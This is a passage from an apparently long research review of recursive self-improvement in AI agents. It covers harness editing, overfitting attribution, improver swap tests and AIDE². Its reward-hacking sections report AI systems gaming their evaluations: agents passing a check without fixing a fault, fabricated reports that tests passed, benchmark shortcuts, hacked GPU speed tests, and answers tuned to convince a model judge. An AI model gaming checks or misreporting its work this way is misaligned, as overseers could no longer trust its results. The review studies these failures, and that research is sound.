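The improver never changed in these experiments, so the results count against harness editing in general, including editing by a fixed improver. They give little support to the middle position.

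Editing did much better in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover, and its score depends on how many actions they take compared with humans. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a well-engineered harness held fixed, and 77.5 when it started from the same harness but could write its own notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread small symbols on the screen and, with only notes, cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared the symbols exactly and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

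Play in these games was limited to 2,000 actions, but writing or running a tool didn't count as an action, so the comparison matched game moves rather than computation. Wang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for editing in five other games where both methods had 12 hours. Editing raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The 12-hour comparison is better evidence that harness edits can beat further attempts when the task is unfamiliar and the game provides detailed feedback.

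Even on ARC-AGI-3, a better base model may matter more than letting the agent write its own tools. The harness's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5, using a version in which the agent can keep notes but not write tools.

Noisy scores can also make a search do worse than a simple rule. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared automated ways of designing agents for AIME mathematics problems. On the test problems, every design the searches selected did worse than a hand-written majority vote. The searches had scored each design only three times, and the selected designs scored lower when the researchers evaluated them ten times. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how far the first paper's other simple methods can replace program evolution, and reports that they do worse in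 three further areas. Its own alternative also leaves the base model unchanged.

### What a rise in score consists of

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, try to measure how much of a gain comes from a better harness. They compare four scores on the tasks that guided the search: the original harness, the evolved harness, the original with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, and the evolved one with its detected shortcuts disabled. The gain then splits into three parts:

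- Overfitting is the evolved harness's score minus its score without the shortcuts.
- Extra test-time computation is the original harness's score with the larger budget minus its ordinary score.
- The remainder is whatever is left.

In one run, harness edits helped a small model solve 13 more of 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 27.1 points. One edit added a warning against large patches, because most successful repairs in the search had been short. Disabling that warning reduced the gain by about three tasks. Giving the original harness an extra attempt solved about three more tasks than before. The remaining seven or so came from changes such as telling the model when its own edit had not changed any file.

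Across 21 settings with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Ding and colleagues treat the remaining 32% or so as an upper bound on general improvement because some shortcuts may have escaped detection.

Many of the shortcuts were blatant. In one set of mathematics questions, a recurring answer option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. It appeared in 21 of the 35 questions used for the search and was right every time. Three systems for evolving harnesses all learned to choose it. Held-out questions from the same source didn't expose the problem, because the option was also right in all 53 test questions where it appeared. With one small model, the evolved harness answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 test questions.

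In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some evolved harnesses stopped calling the language model and followed fixed rules about where to find objects and how to heat or clean them. One of these harnesses still solved 93.3% of held-out games. Such a program takes little compute and might suit someone who only wanted to play ALFWorld, but it would be little use in a household that worked differently. Whether this counts as overfitting therefore depends on what the harness is for.

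The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 settings used ALFWorld or the mathematics questions. In the five settings that used SWE-bench, the remainder averaged about 90%. But two of those five harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks, even though they had no detected shortcuts and used no extra computation, so a large remainder can include luck and subtler overfitting.

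In most of the settings, a separate, stronger model proposed the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own harness in three of them. Its whole gain on the mathematics questions came from overfitting. On a test of creative associations, 75% of its gain came from extra computation, and on SWE-bench there was no gain.

### Whether edits follow the failures

If a loop's edits ignored the failed tasks that prompted them, the loop would just be trying variants of the agent and keeping the lucky or useful ones.

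*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) used public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether the failed task behind an edit affects which tasks the new agent solves. The system picks that task at random from the old agent's failures, so if the choice makes no difference, the new agent should be no more likely to solve it than the others. In 145 edits, 12 new agents solved the task behind the edit, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely.

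The edits could still have been useful, because an edit that fixes a cause common to every failure would help other tasks as much as the one that prompted it. But much of the improvement may have come from selection. In a simulation where the edits had no effect on average and the loop kept the better agents, the best score reached a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Because the simulation took its settings from the same runs, this shows only that selection could have been enough to produce the real score.

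Self-editing may have beaten a fixed editor in the original experiment partly because it produced more working agents to choose from. In the logs, about 49% of self-edits on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% of edits by the starting agent.

Rong He then ran controlled experiments in which small models revised their own instructions for reasoning questions. When a model saw a question it had gotten wrong, together with the correct answer, its revision fixed that question in 14 of 27 cases, nearly twice the 7.6 expected by chance. Yet the revisions lowered the overall score by an average of 19 points because they broke more answers than they fixed, often by rewriting the line that controlled answer length and format.

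A second study prevented the model from editing that line and varied the feedback. The model saw the failed question, another failure from the same category, or a failure from a different category. With Qwen3-4B, seeing the failed question led to a repair 20 percentage points more often than seeing another failure from the same category. With Phi-4-mini, the difference was seven points and could have been due to chance.

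Feedback helped on held-out questions mainly when many failures had the same fixable cause. In one test, the researcher planted a rule telling Qwen3-4B to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Two self-revision loops and GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts, all removed the rule and gained between 13 and 15 points. With clean instructions, none gained even one point on average. Some natural faults were also fixable, such as an agent's habit of comparing prices in dollars with prices in cents.

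Editing the harness should work best when an agent has a few common faults, which partly explains the large early gains from weak starting harnesses. Once those faults are fixed, trying the task again may help more than editing the harness again.

### When the gains have to shrink

Repeated sampling can only find solutions that the current agent has some chance of producing. An edit to the agent's code might make new solutions possible, for example by adding a tool that reads a file format the agent couldn't read before. If so, self-modification could keep helping after more sampling no longer did.

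Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss when this can last, in what they call a "stationarity dichotomy". Let quality be a score between 0 and 1, starting at V₀, and let ηₜ be the average gain in round *t*. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1 can have at most eight rounds in which it gains 0.05 or more, so its gains must shrink towards zero. A system can keep gaining at least some fixed amount every round only if quality has no upper limit. That kind of growth cannot appear on a benchmark with a top score of 100%, whether or not the agent modifies itself.

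Applying this to an agent with frozen weights rests on the assumptions that rewriting the harness can increase what the agent can reach, and that the base model sets a ceiling no harness can raise. Under these assumptions, progress has to level off eventually, but it needn't slow steadily on the way. Neither assumption has been proven. Even if there is a ceiling, nobody knows how high it is for a model that can write and run its own programs.

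The two cases also leave out gains that shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. So on an open-ended measure, shrinking gains wouldn't prove that a ceiling exists.

In the experiment on the 55 software problems, each agent could revise its work over four rounds. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. Part of this decline was inevitable, because problems the agent had already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds and the remaining ones were harder. In real programming sessions, successive commits also changed less and less code, but the same was true of human programmers' commits before AI tools existed.

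They propose a better test but haven't run it. It would keep the base model fixed, add abilities to the harness one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent could solve at least once in many attempts. If that number rose, the harness changes would be helping the agent solve tasks that more sampling could not. If it stayed flat, they would only be helping the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, which can still save money.

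### How many tasks repay a search

Advocates of self-modification can reply that an edit costs money once, while repeated attempts cost money on every task. A search for edits that looks wasteful on a benchmark of 100 tasks may be worthwhile for a company with 100,000. An edited agent may also need no tests once in use, whereas repeated sampling always needs a way to choose among the answers.

Let C be the cost of the search, *r* the cost per task of getting a certain success rate through repeated attempts, and *e* the cost per task of getting the same rate with the edited harness. The search pays for itself after this many tasks:

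n = C / (r − e)

Suppose one attempt with the original harness costs 50 cents and each task takes four attempts, or $2. If the edited agent does equally well in one attempt costing 60 cents, it saves $1.40 per task. A search that tests 80 agents on 60 tasks takes 4,800 runs and costs $2,400, which the savings would cover after about 1,700 tasks. At the same saving per task, it would take 5,000 tasks to cover SICA's $7,000, about 15,700 to cover the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000, and only six to cover ELITE's $8.

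Cheaper searches therefore strengthen the advocates' reply. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes a loop that uses a language model to compare proposed edits and runs expensive tests only on the most promising agents. The paper reports better results than earlier self-editing systems on the full Polyglot benchmark, at lower cost.

Real savings can be much smaller than $1.40, or negative. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) calculated when automatically designed agents became cheaper per correct answer than hand-designed ones. The search for new designs paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on two of four datasets, and never did on the other two. On one of those two, a set of multilingual mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 38% to over 50%, but the new agents also cost more to run.

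For example, an agent that answers 60% of questions correctly at one cent per question costs 1.67 cents per correct answer. One that answers 70% correctly at 1.2 cents per question costs 1.71 cents per correct answer, so using it can never recover the cost of the search that found it. Still, cost per correct answer is the wrong measure for someone who badly needs the extra 10 percentage points.

The reply works best when later tasks are similar to those used in the search. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents wrote their own tools and called each one about ten times on average. *MetaAgent* (2025) reports that designing one agent system for a whole type of task cost less than designing a new one for each case, though it tested only 11 tasks.

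Poor transfer can erase the savings. Suppose the $2,400 edit helps with only half of later tasks, and the other half still need four attempts, now at 60 cents each. The agent saves $1.40 on each task in the first half but loses 40 cents on each in the second. The average saving falls to 50 cents, so it takes 4,800 tasks to recover the $2,400. If the edit helps with a quarter of tasks, the average saving is five cents and it takes 48,000. If it helps with less than about 22% of tasks, the money is never recovered.

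The evidence on transfer is mixed. AIDE²'s best agent did well on held-out benchmarks, but the evolved harnesses on Terminal-Bench gained nothing on average. Excluding ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues found that the held-out gain was less than half the original gain in eight of 15 settings. Choosing a harness by its score on separate validation tasks improved held-out results in ten of 16 settings and worsened them in six.

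An edit also has to stay useful long enough to make up for the computation used to find it. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits carried over to a newer model, but others barely helped any model except the one they were written for. A team that runs 100 tasks a day would make up for the 4,800-task search in about seven weeks. Making up for the 48,000-task search would take 16 months, and by then the team would probably have replaced the base model.

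## Whether the improver itself gets better

If a self-modifying system got better at finding improvements, each search would use fewer resources or find more than the one before. Much of the case for letting an improver rewrite itself depends on whether this happens.

Good scores are weak evidence that the improver itself gets better. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes programs for research problems and, while it works, revises its own search strategy, memory and diagnostic tools. It can also correct flaws in the procedures it uses to make these revisions. On ten programming-contest problems, its mean held-out performance was 20.5% better than that of EvoX, a rival that can adapt fewer of its own parts. But an agent with a good, fixed way of revising itself might have scored just as well, so we can't infer that Organon's later revisions were better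 than its early ones.

### Why rising scores don't settle the question

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with a system that passes through two states, A and B, which both score zero on the benchmark. Any improver gains an average of 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. Suppose a self-modifying loop starts at A with its original improver and later reaches B with a rewritten one. It will log a gain of 0.1 and then 0.8, so the improver will seem to have become eight times as good, though the rewriting made no difference.

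Systems with the same score can easily differ a lot in how hard they are to improve. An agent that can't do a task and one that solves it but returns the answer in the wrong format both score zero, though a single edit could fix the second.

The example has four possible combinations of improver and starting point:

| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | 0.1 (in the log) | 0.8 (never tried) |
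| Rewritten improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (in the log) |

If the rewritten improver could gain 0.5 from A, it would be much better than the original, but the log would look the same. Running the loop again wouldn't reveal the difference if each state always came with the same improver, because every run would include the same two combinations of state and improver.

Shrinking gains are just as ambiguous. In three successive rounds, a system called ECG-RSI gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven external benchmarks. Its improver may have got worse, stayed the same, or even got better while the easy gains ran out.

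A swap test tries the missing combinations by giving both improvers the same starting system and budget, then testing the results on held-out tasks. In the example, both improvers would gain 0.1 from A, so the apparent eightfold improvement would disappear. The starting systems have to be identical, not just equal in score, since A and B already have the same score. A result from one starting system may not hold for another, so it is better to use several.

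Many studies compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver is frozen. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen version, for example, the starting agent made every edit. This comparison tests whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run, which may be all a developer wants to know. But the two loops soon work on different agents, which may account for some of the difference in their results, so the comparison can't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one.

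A researcher can run a swap test even on a coding agent that edits itself, where the improver and the product are the same program. The researcher gives the first and last versions of the agent identical copies of another agent to edit.

### Improvers that improved

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* with a "seed improver", which prompts a language model several times for a better version of a program and returns the best one. When they ran the improver on itself, GPT-4 suggested several standard search methods, including beam search, which develops a few promising candidates side by side, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

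STOP's improver is a self-contained program, so a swap test is straightforward. Zelikman and colleagues ran successive versions on the same held-out tasks, with the same initial solutions. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver produced significantly better programs than the seed did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the rewriting didn't help with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. So even in 2023 an improver could get better by rewriting itself, if the model behind it was good enough. But the set of tasks was small, and Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the model stayed the same.

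The developers of hyperagents, which can edit both the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes, ran a frozen-improver comparison and something close to a swap test. For the frozen-improver comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 rounds, on two jobs at once. One job was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives scores on held-out tasks, with medians for the three loops:

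| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same loop with the improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Freezing the improver hurt results far more here than in the original Darwin Gödel Machine, where a frozen improver still achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the initial improver simple, and it seems to have been very weak. The starting agent scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format, yet at least three of the five runs with the frozen improver still scored zero after 100 rounds.

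The comparison with the customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder test. Hyperagents scored higher on both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The best-supported claim is therefore that an improver that rewrites itself can work without being adapted by hand to each new kind of task. That would be useful, but the results don't show that it beats a well-designed improver.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the evolved improvers could handle an unfamiliar task. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and had them produce agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 rounds and couldn't change during the test. Its score, called improvement@50, was the test score of the best agent it produced minus that of the agent it started with. The original improver had a median score of zero. Improvers from the customised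 Darwin Gödel Machine also produced little gain, while the transferred hyperagents produced a large one.

But the transferred improvers brought their own task-performing agents, so they didn't start from the same place as the original improver. An agent that had already learned to return its answers in a required format, for instance, might have been much easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore don't count the experiment as a swap test. In a revision dated November 2026, after Chen, Zhu and Zheng had collected their data, Zhang and colleagues use a further experiment to attribute nearly all of the benefit to the transferred improver. If that holds up, it is good evidence that an improver can get better in a general way. But the improver started from a very low level, and their examples of what it learned, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance, are features an engineer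 might have included from the start.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, ran a cleaner test. Their system can improve a language model by generating training data from the model's own attempts, editing the harness or retraining the weights. A scheduler chooses the next step and can rewrite the instructions for proposing each kind of change. After each complete cycle, a "meta agent" revises the scheduler's own instructions, such as how much evidence to require before starting a training run. The same language model fills all these roles, so none of the gain comes from a stronger teacher model.

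The swap test used two copies of one system. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget and the same protected data. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. Claiming that an improver has got better requires this kind of evidence, and the 2.3-point difference is big enough to matter in practice.

This result covers one revision, tested on coding and science questions with machine-checkable answers. If every later revision also multiplied the gain by 7.2/4.9, or about 1.47, five revisions would multiply it by almost seven. But if the first revision mainly corrected a poor rule for allocating the budget, the next might add nothing. Researchers would have to repeat the swap test after each revision to distinguish these cases. The loop never revises the meta agent, and neither the scheduler nor the meta agent can change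 the evaluator or the rule for releasing a new version. Someone who wants a fixed evaluator but would tolerate some editing of the improver could accept this design.

### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE² is an interesting test case because its outer agent rewrites a research agent that is itself a kind of improver. On each task, the research agent tries changes to some code until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one solution. Its grade is made up of hidden scores on tasks in machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimisation and the design of harnesses for other agents. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher grade should reflect better research methods rather than more spending.

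Srikanth and colleagues started the loop with a stripped-down version of their company's older research agent. This version always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Over the eight days, the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's production agent on the same tasks.

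The final research agent chooses among five strategies for drafting solutions. Every five steps, it tries a different strategy on its best solution, in case the current one has stopped working. It also replaces the full history with a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this made its prompts about one-fiftieth as long as the starting agent's by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

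The three complete runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3, which is close to the 4.2 calculated for 99 useless proposals. The evidence of improvement therefore comes from the four held-out benchmarks. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based weather model, and FML-Bench uses the code of real machine-learning research projects. The table gives average scores, plus or minus one standard error:

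| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by at least two and a half standard errors on every benchmark, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It also exploited flawed scoring less often on a separate set of tasks. Its advantage over the production agent was clear only on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent already roughly matched the production agent. On WeatherBench 2 the advantage was large but came from three runs of one task, and on the other two benchmarks the final and production agents were about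 level. The two rewrites the loop accepted after step 47 made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench.

The final harness also helped models that the loop hadn't used. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 a run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting one. On MLE-Bench, though, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5.

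All this is evidence about the agent the loop produced rather than about the improver, because the production agent proposed every rewrite in the main run. Still, it suggests that the loop had produced a good candidate for the outer agent's job, since a research agent's purpose is to improve code.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues compared the agent from step 47 with the production agent at proposing rewrites. They call the experiment an ignition test, because progress could speed up only if the agents a loop discovers are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them. Both agents started by rewriting the same step-47 agent, and each made three runs of 50 steps.

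The final grades averaged 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent may have been faster, since its average reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues saw no obvious decline when the discovered agent took over, but they describe the result as inconclusive because three runs per agent were too few to show which was better.

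By a rough calculation, three runs can reveal only large differences. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, one side would have to lead by about 0.02 for the difference to stand out, and the entire main run had gained only 0.075. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many runs. The loops also used the final grades to choose rewrites, so a proper comparison would have to test the final agents on held-out benchmarks too. Srikanth and colleagues say that this would be prohibitively expensive.

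Even a confirmed tie could support the case for self-modification, because it would mean that 47 steps had turned a stripped-down agent into an improver as good as the production agent, the company's best. To find out whether the agent had become a better improver along the way, the experiment would also need a third set of runs in which the starting agent proposed the rewrites. But the test gives a company no clear reason to put the discovered agent in charge, since AIDE² did not do measurably worse with the human-built improver.

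### How many studies have run the test

To find out how often researchers test such claims, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a large archive of research papers for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants in titles and abstracts, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 papers, 106 of them posted since the beginning of September. In 114, researchers had run a loop and reported what happened, and 90 of these called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. Among the 90:

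| What the study reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| A comparison with a matched budget | 37% |
| Two or more repeated runs of the whole loop, each independently evaluated | 22% |

Almost three-quarters of the studies ran their loop only once or didn't give the number of runs. This matters because the best result of a search is often partly luck. In a study of a system called Athanor, the "best" candidate's first score was higher than its average on later tests in 19 of 23 cases. The best results from single runs of another system, MedForge-RSI, often disappeared when its developers repeated the experiment.

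Twenty-six of the 90 studies claimed that the improver itself got better. Twenty-three of those made a relevant comparison, and 22 of the comparisons favoured the new method. But only four studies ran a swap test with a matched budget. Another three ran swap tests without reporting that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. The other nine made less direct comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator or comparing their system with a different method.

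STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four. The third, Sivia, applied an initial and a learned method of updating skills to the same skill, and the learned one did better. In the fourth, MASS, a later version of a model designed workflows better than the original did. This evidence is weaker because the gains were in scores given by language models, one of which had also generated the synthetic tasks. MASS showed no gain on two benchmarks with executable tests. So the matched tests mostly favour the newer improver, but there are very few of them, and researchers may be less likely to publish a swap test that their system failed.

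The percentages are probably too high. A language-model assistant proposed the initial classifications. A person then classified a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies that called their work recursive self-improvement had used tasks that played no part in selection, instead of 60%, and 14% had evaluated repeated runs, instead of 22%. Nobody individually checked most of the classifications outside the sample. The sample is small, so the corrected figures are uncertain too.

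The count of swap tests is more reliable, because an independent coder examined every study that claimed a better improver, but it still involved judgement. The two sets of classifications initially matched on the type of comparison for 81% of the studies examined. Chen, Zhu and Zheng then tightened their rule so that everything except the improver had to be identical at the start. Without that change, the count would have been five of 26 instead of four. They also recorded only what the papers reported, so the lack of a recorded test does not mean that an improver failed one.

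Searching for a phrase misses similar work under other names, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 20 well-known studies of self-improvement, most of them outside the original search. Eight claimed that the improver itself got better, and only STOP had run a matched swap test.

Cost is part of the explanation, as it was for AIDE², but some loops are now cheap. Ten rounds of ELITE, the method that chooses edits by reading them, cost about $8. At that price, a swap test with twenty runs on each side would cost about $320, plus the cost of testing the resulting agents.

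## What happens when a system can influence its own evaluation

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score on an imperfect measure without equally improving what the measure was meant to track. GenProg did this by deleting functionality to pass tests, and one EURISKO heuristic did it by assigning itself credit for other heuristics' conjectures. Any system that optimises a score can do it, whether or not it modifies itself.

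Self-modification makes reward hacking more serious because the process keeps changes that raise the score, and later versions inherit them. A shortcut may even become part of the system that proposes the next change.

Shortcuts can take over even if they are rare. Suppose a loop tests 50 proposals a round and keeps the one with the highest score. About 5% are real improvements worth two points, and 1% exploit a fault in the evaluator to gain ten. At least one exploit will appear in about 40% of rounds (1 − 0.99^50), and the loop will select an exploit in each of those rounds. After five rounds, about 92% of such loops will have adopted an exploit. An archive offers little protection, because the version with the exploit looks best.

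The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case like this when Zhang and colleagues used it to try to correct a fault in the agent's behaviour. With very long prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and a plausible result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 150 iterations and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. One agent partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 by satisfying the check without fixing the fault, so a loop that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent.

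The agents couldn't see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when agents could see the code, so hiding it reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

### A robot that passed its tests

An evaluator can also give misleading results when the system isn't trying to game it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes coding agents that wrote and revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Before accepting a change, the system replayed the failure the change was meant to fix, then compared the old and new software on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The system kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

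One reason was that the evaluator's test for what the robot could reach was wrong. For much of the run, any target inside a sphere around the base of the arm counted as reachable. The agent learned to park the robot so that the target was on the sphere's surface. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimetre of that surface, and the arm then failed to reach the object. Wang doesn't consider this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent did what it was told and "it was told wrong things".

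Some of the tests were also too weak. The system accepted about two dozen changes because they worked on the same recorded failures that the agent had studied. When the system reran comparisons where the old and new software had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

Bad evaluation is only part of the explanation, because even a real improvement may not help much with a long task. The fridge task had about 15 steps, and most runs failed early. Suppose a change raises the success rate of a grasp from 50% to 80%, but the robot reaches the grasp in only 5% of runs and finishes the task after only 10% of successful grasps. The overall success rate then rises by just 0.15 percentage points (0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1). One change to grasping did win repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next five rounds brought no success on any task.

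The robot also had no model that could interpret the phrase "the top shelf". The coding agent tried to compensate by adding geometric rules, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. In the last twenty rounds, the robot always failed to find the shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. A fairly small vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, found it in all four recorded views that Wang tried.

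The agent did much better when the evaluator identified the right problem. The target condiments started out of the robot's view, and the agent first tried to choose among similar-looking objects it could see. After people corrected the evaluator to report that the target wasn't visible, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a working search skill.

This was a single run without a control, so we can't say how much each fault contributed. The coding agents didn't rewrite themselves, so keeping the improver fixed evidently doesn't protect against a bad evaluator.

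### Answers that convince the judge

Many kinds of work have no executable test, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that learned from its own judgments. The model answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made it more likely to give the kinds of answer it had accepted. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but neither the model nor the training process had access to this check.

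On the full test set, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing, not just the judge more lenient, because the original judge, held fixed, also accepted more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy didn't widen, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

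Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had models from three families judge the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved. In one run, this panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The judges tended to accept the same plausible mistakes, so requiring them to agree gave less protection than one might expect.

The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If its accuracy is *a*, the judge can overstate it by at most 1 − *a*, because it can't wrongly accept more answers than the model gets wrong. Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, which made a gap of almost 80 points possible. When the model could reason, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The main result therefore applies to tasks that a system usually gets wrong,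 and doesn't show that the results of every model-judged loop are mostly false.

Asking the judge to work out the answer while it looked at the proposed one still left it accepting 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one reduced that to 1.2%. This remedy works if the judge can solve the problem and there is one answer to compare, but it would be much harder to apply to a research paper or a redesign of an agent.

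Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 24 of the 114 studies they examined described a similar gap, in which gains in the loop's own scores carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. In six of the 24, the gap affected a rival method, a reduced version or a rejected candidate, not the proposed system. 24 out of 114 isn't a failure rate, because most studies didn't report results in a form that would reveal such a gap.

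### Less reward hacking in AIDE²

One self-improvement run gives evidence in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from the main AIDE² run on writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The self-improvement loop had not used this kind of task. Each agent tried to make a kernel faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network, to measure how much of the speedup remained.

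They did this for 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The starting agent hacked the speed test in 55% of them (about 21 cases), the agent from step 47 in 39% (about 15), the final agent in 32% (about 12), and the company's human-built agent in 39% (about 15). The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, though chance could account for some of it. The final agent hacked the test in only three fewer cases than the human-built one, which is too small a difference to show that it was better.

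The loop's design probably helped reduce reward hacking, though nobody had given it that goal. An agent that exploited quirks in the scores it could see would tend to do worse on the hidden scores the loop used for selection. The final agent's prompts also included a reminder that private data would decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues say their results don't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking.

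The final agent also contained a small patch for a faulty scoring script. On one task, a single failed test case had made the script crash on all the others. The patch is encouraging, because the agent could have tried to exploit the fault instead. But an agent that can repair a scoring script may also be able to damage one. This patch may also have raised the agent's score, so a loop that selected only for score might have kept it too.

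These hacking rates come from three agents in a single line of descent. If reward hacking were as likely to rise as to fall between one tested agent and the next, a quarter of such lines would show two falls in a row. Another run might keep a rewrite that also exploits the hidden scores, and its descendants would inherit it. Researchers would have to repeat the whole loop many times and measure hacking in the final agents to find out which outcome is more common. Running some loops without hidden scores would show whether the separation caused the fall.

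### Evaluators that change too

A fixed evaluator has its own disadvantages. A benchmark may become too easy, and for work such as writing scientific papers there may be no benchmark at all. Some researchers therefore let the evaluator improve along with the agent. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that does this in stages:

1. During each stage, one evaluator stays frozen and grades all the agents' work.
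2. Meanwhile, the system develops possible replacements. It tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the stage, a replacement takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on that set.
4. The system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades earlier work when it needs to.

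The fixed examples are essential. If a reviewer accepts 40% of an agent's papers in one stage and its successor accepts 60% in the next, the papers may have improved or the new reviewer may be more lenient. A loop that chose reviewers by how highly they rated its own papers would end up with one that accepted everything. The fixed examples limit how much worse a replacement can be than its predecessor. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within two points of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most four points worse.

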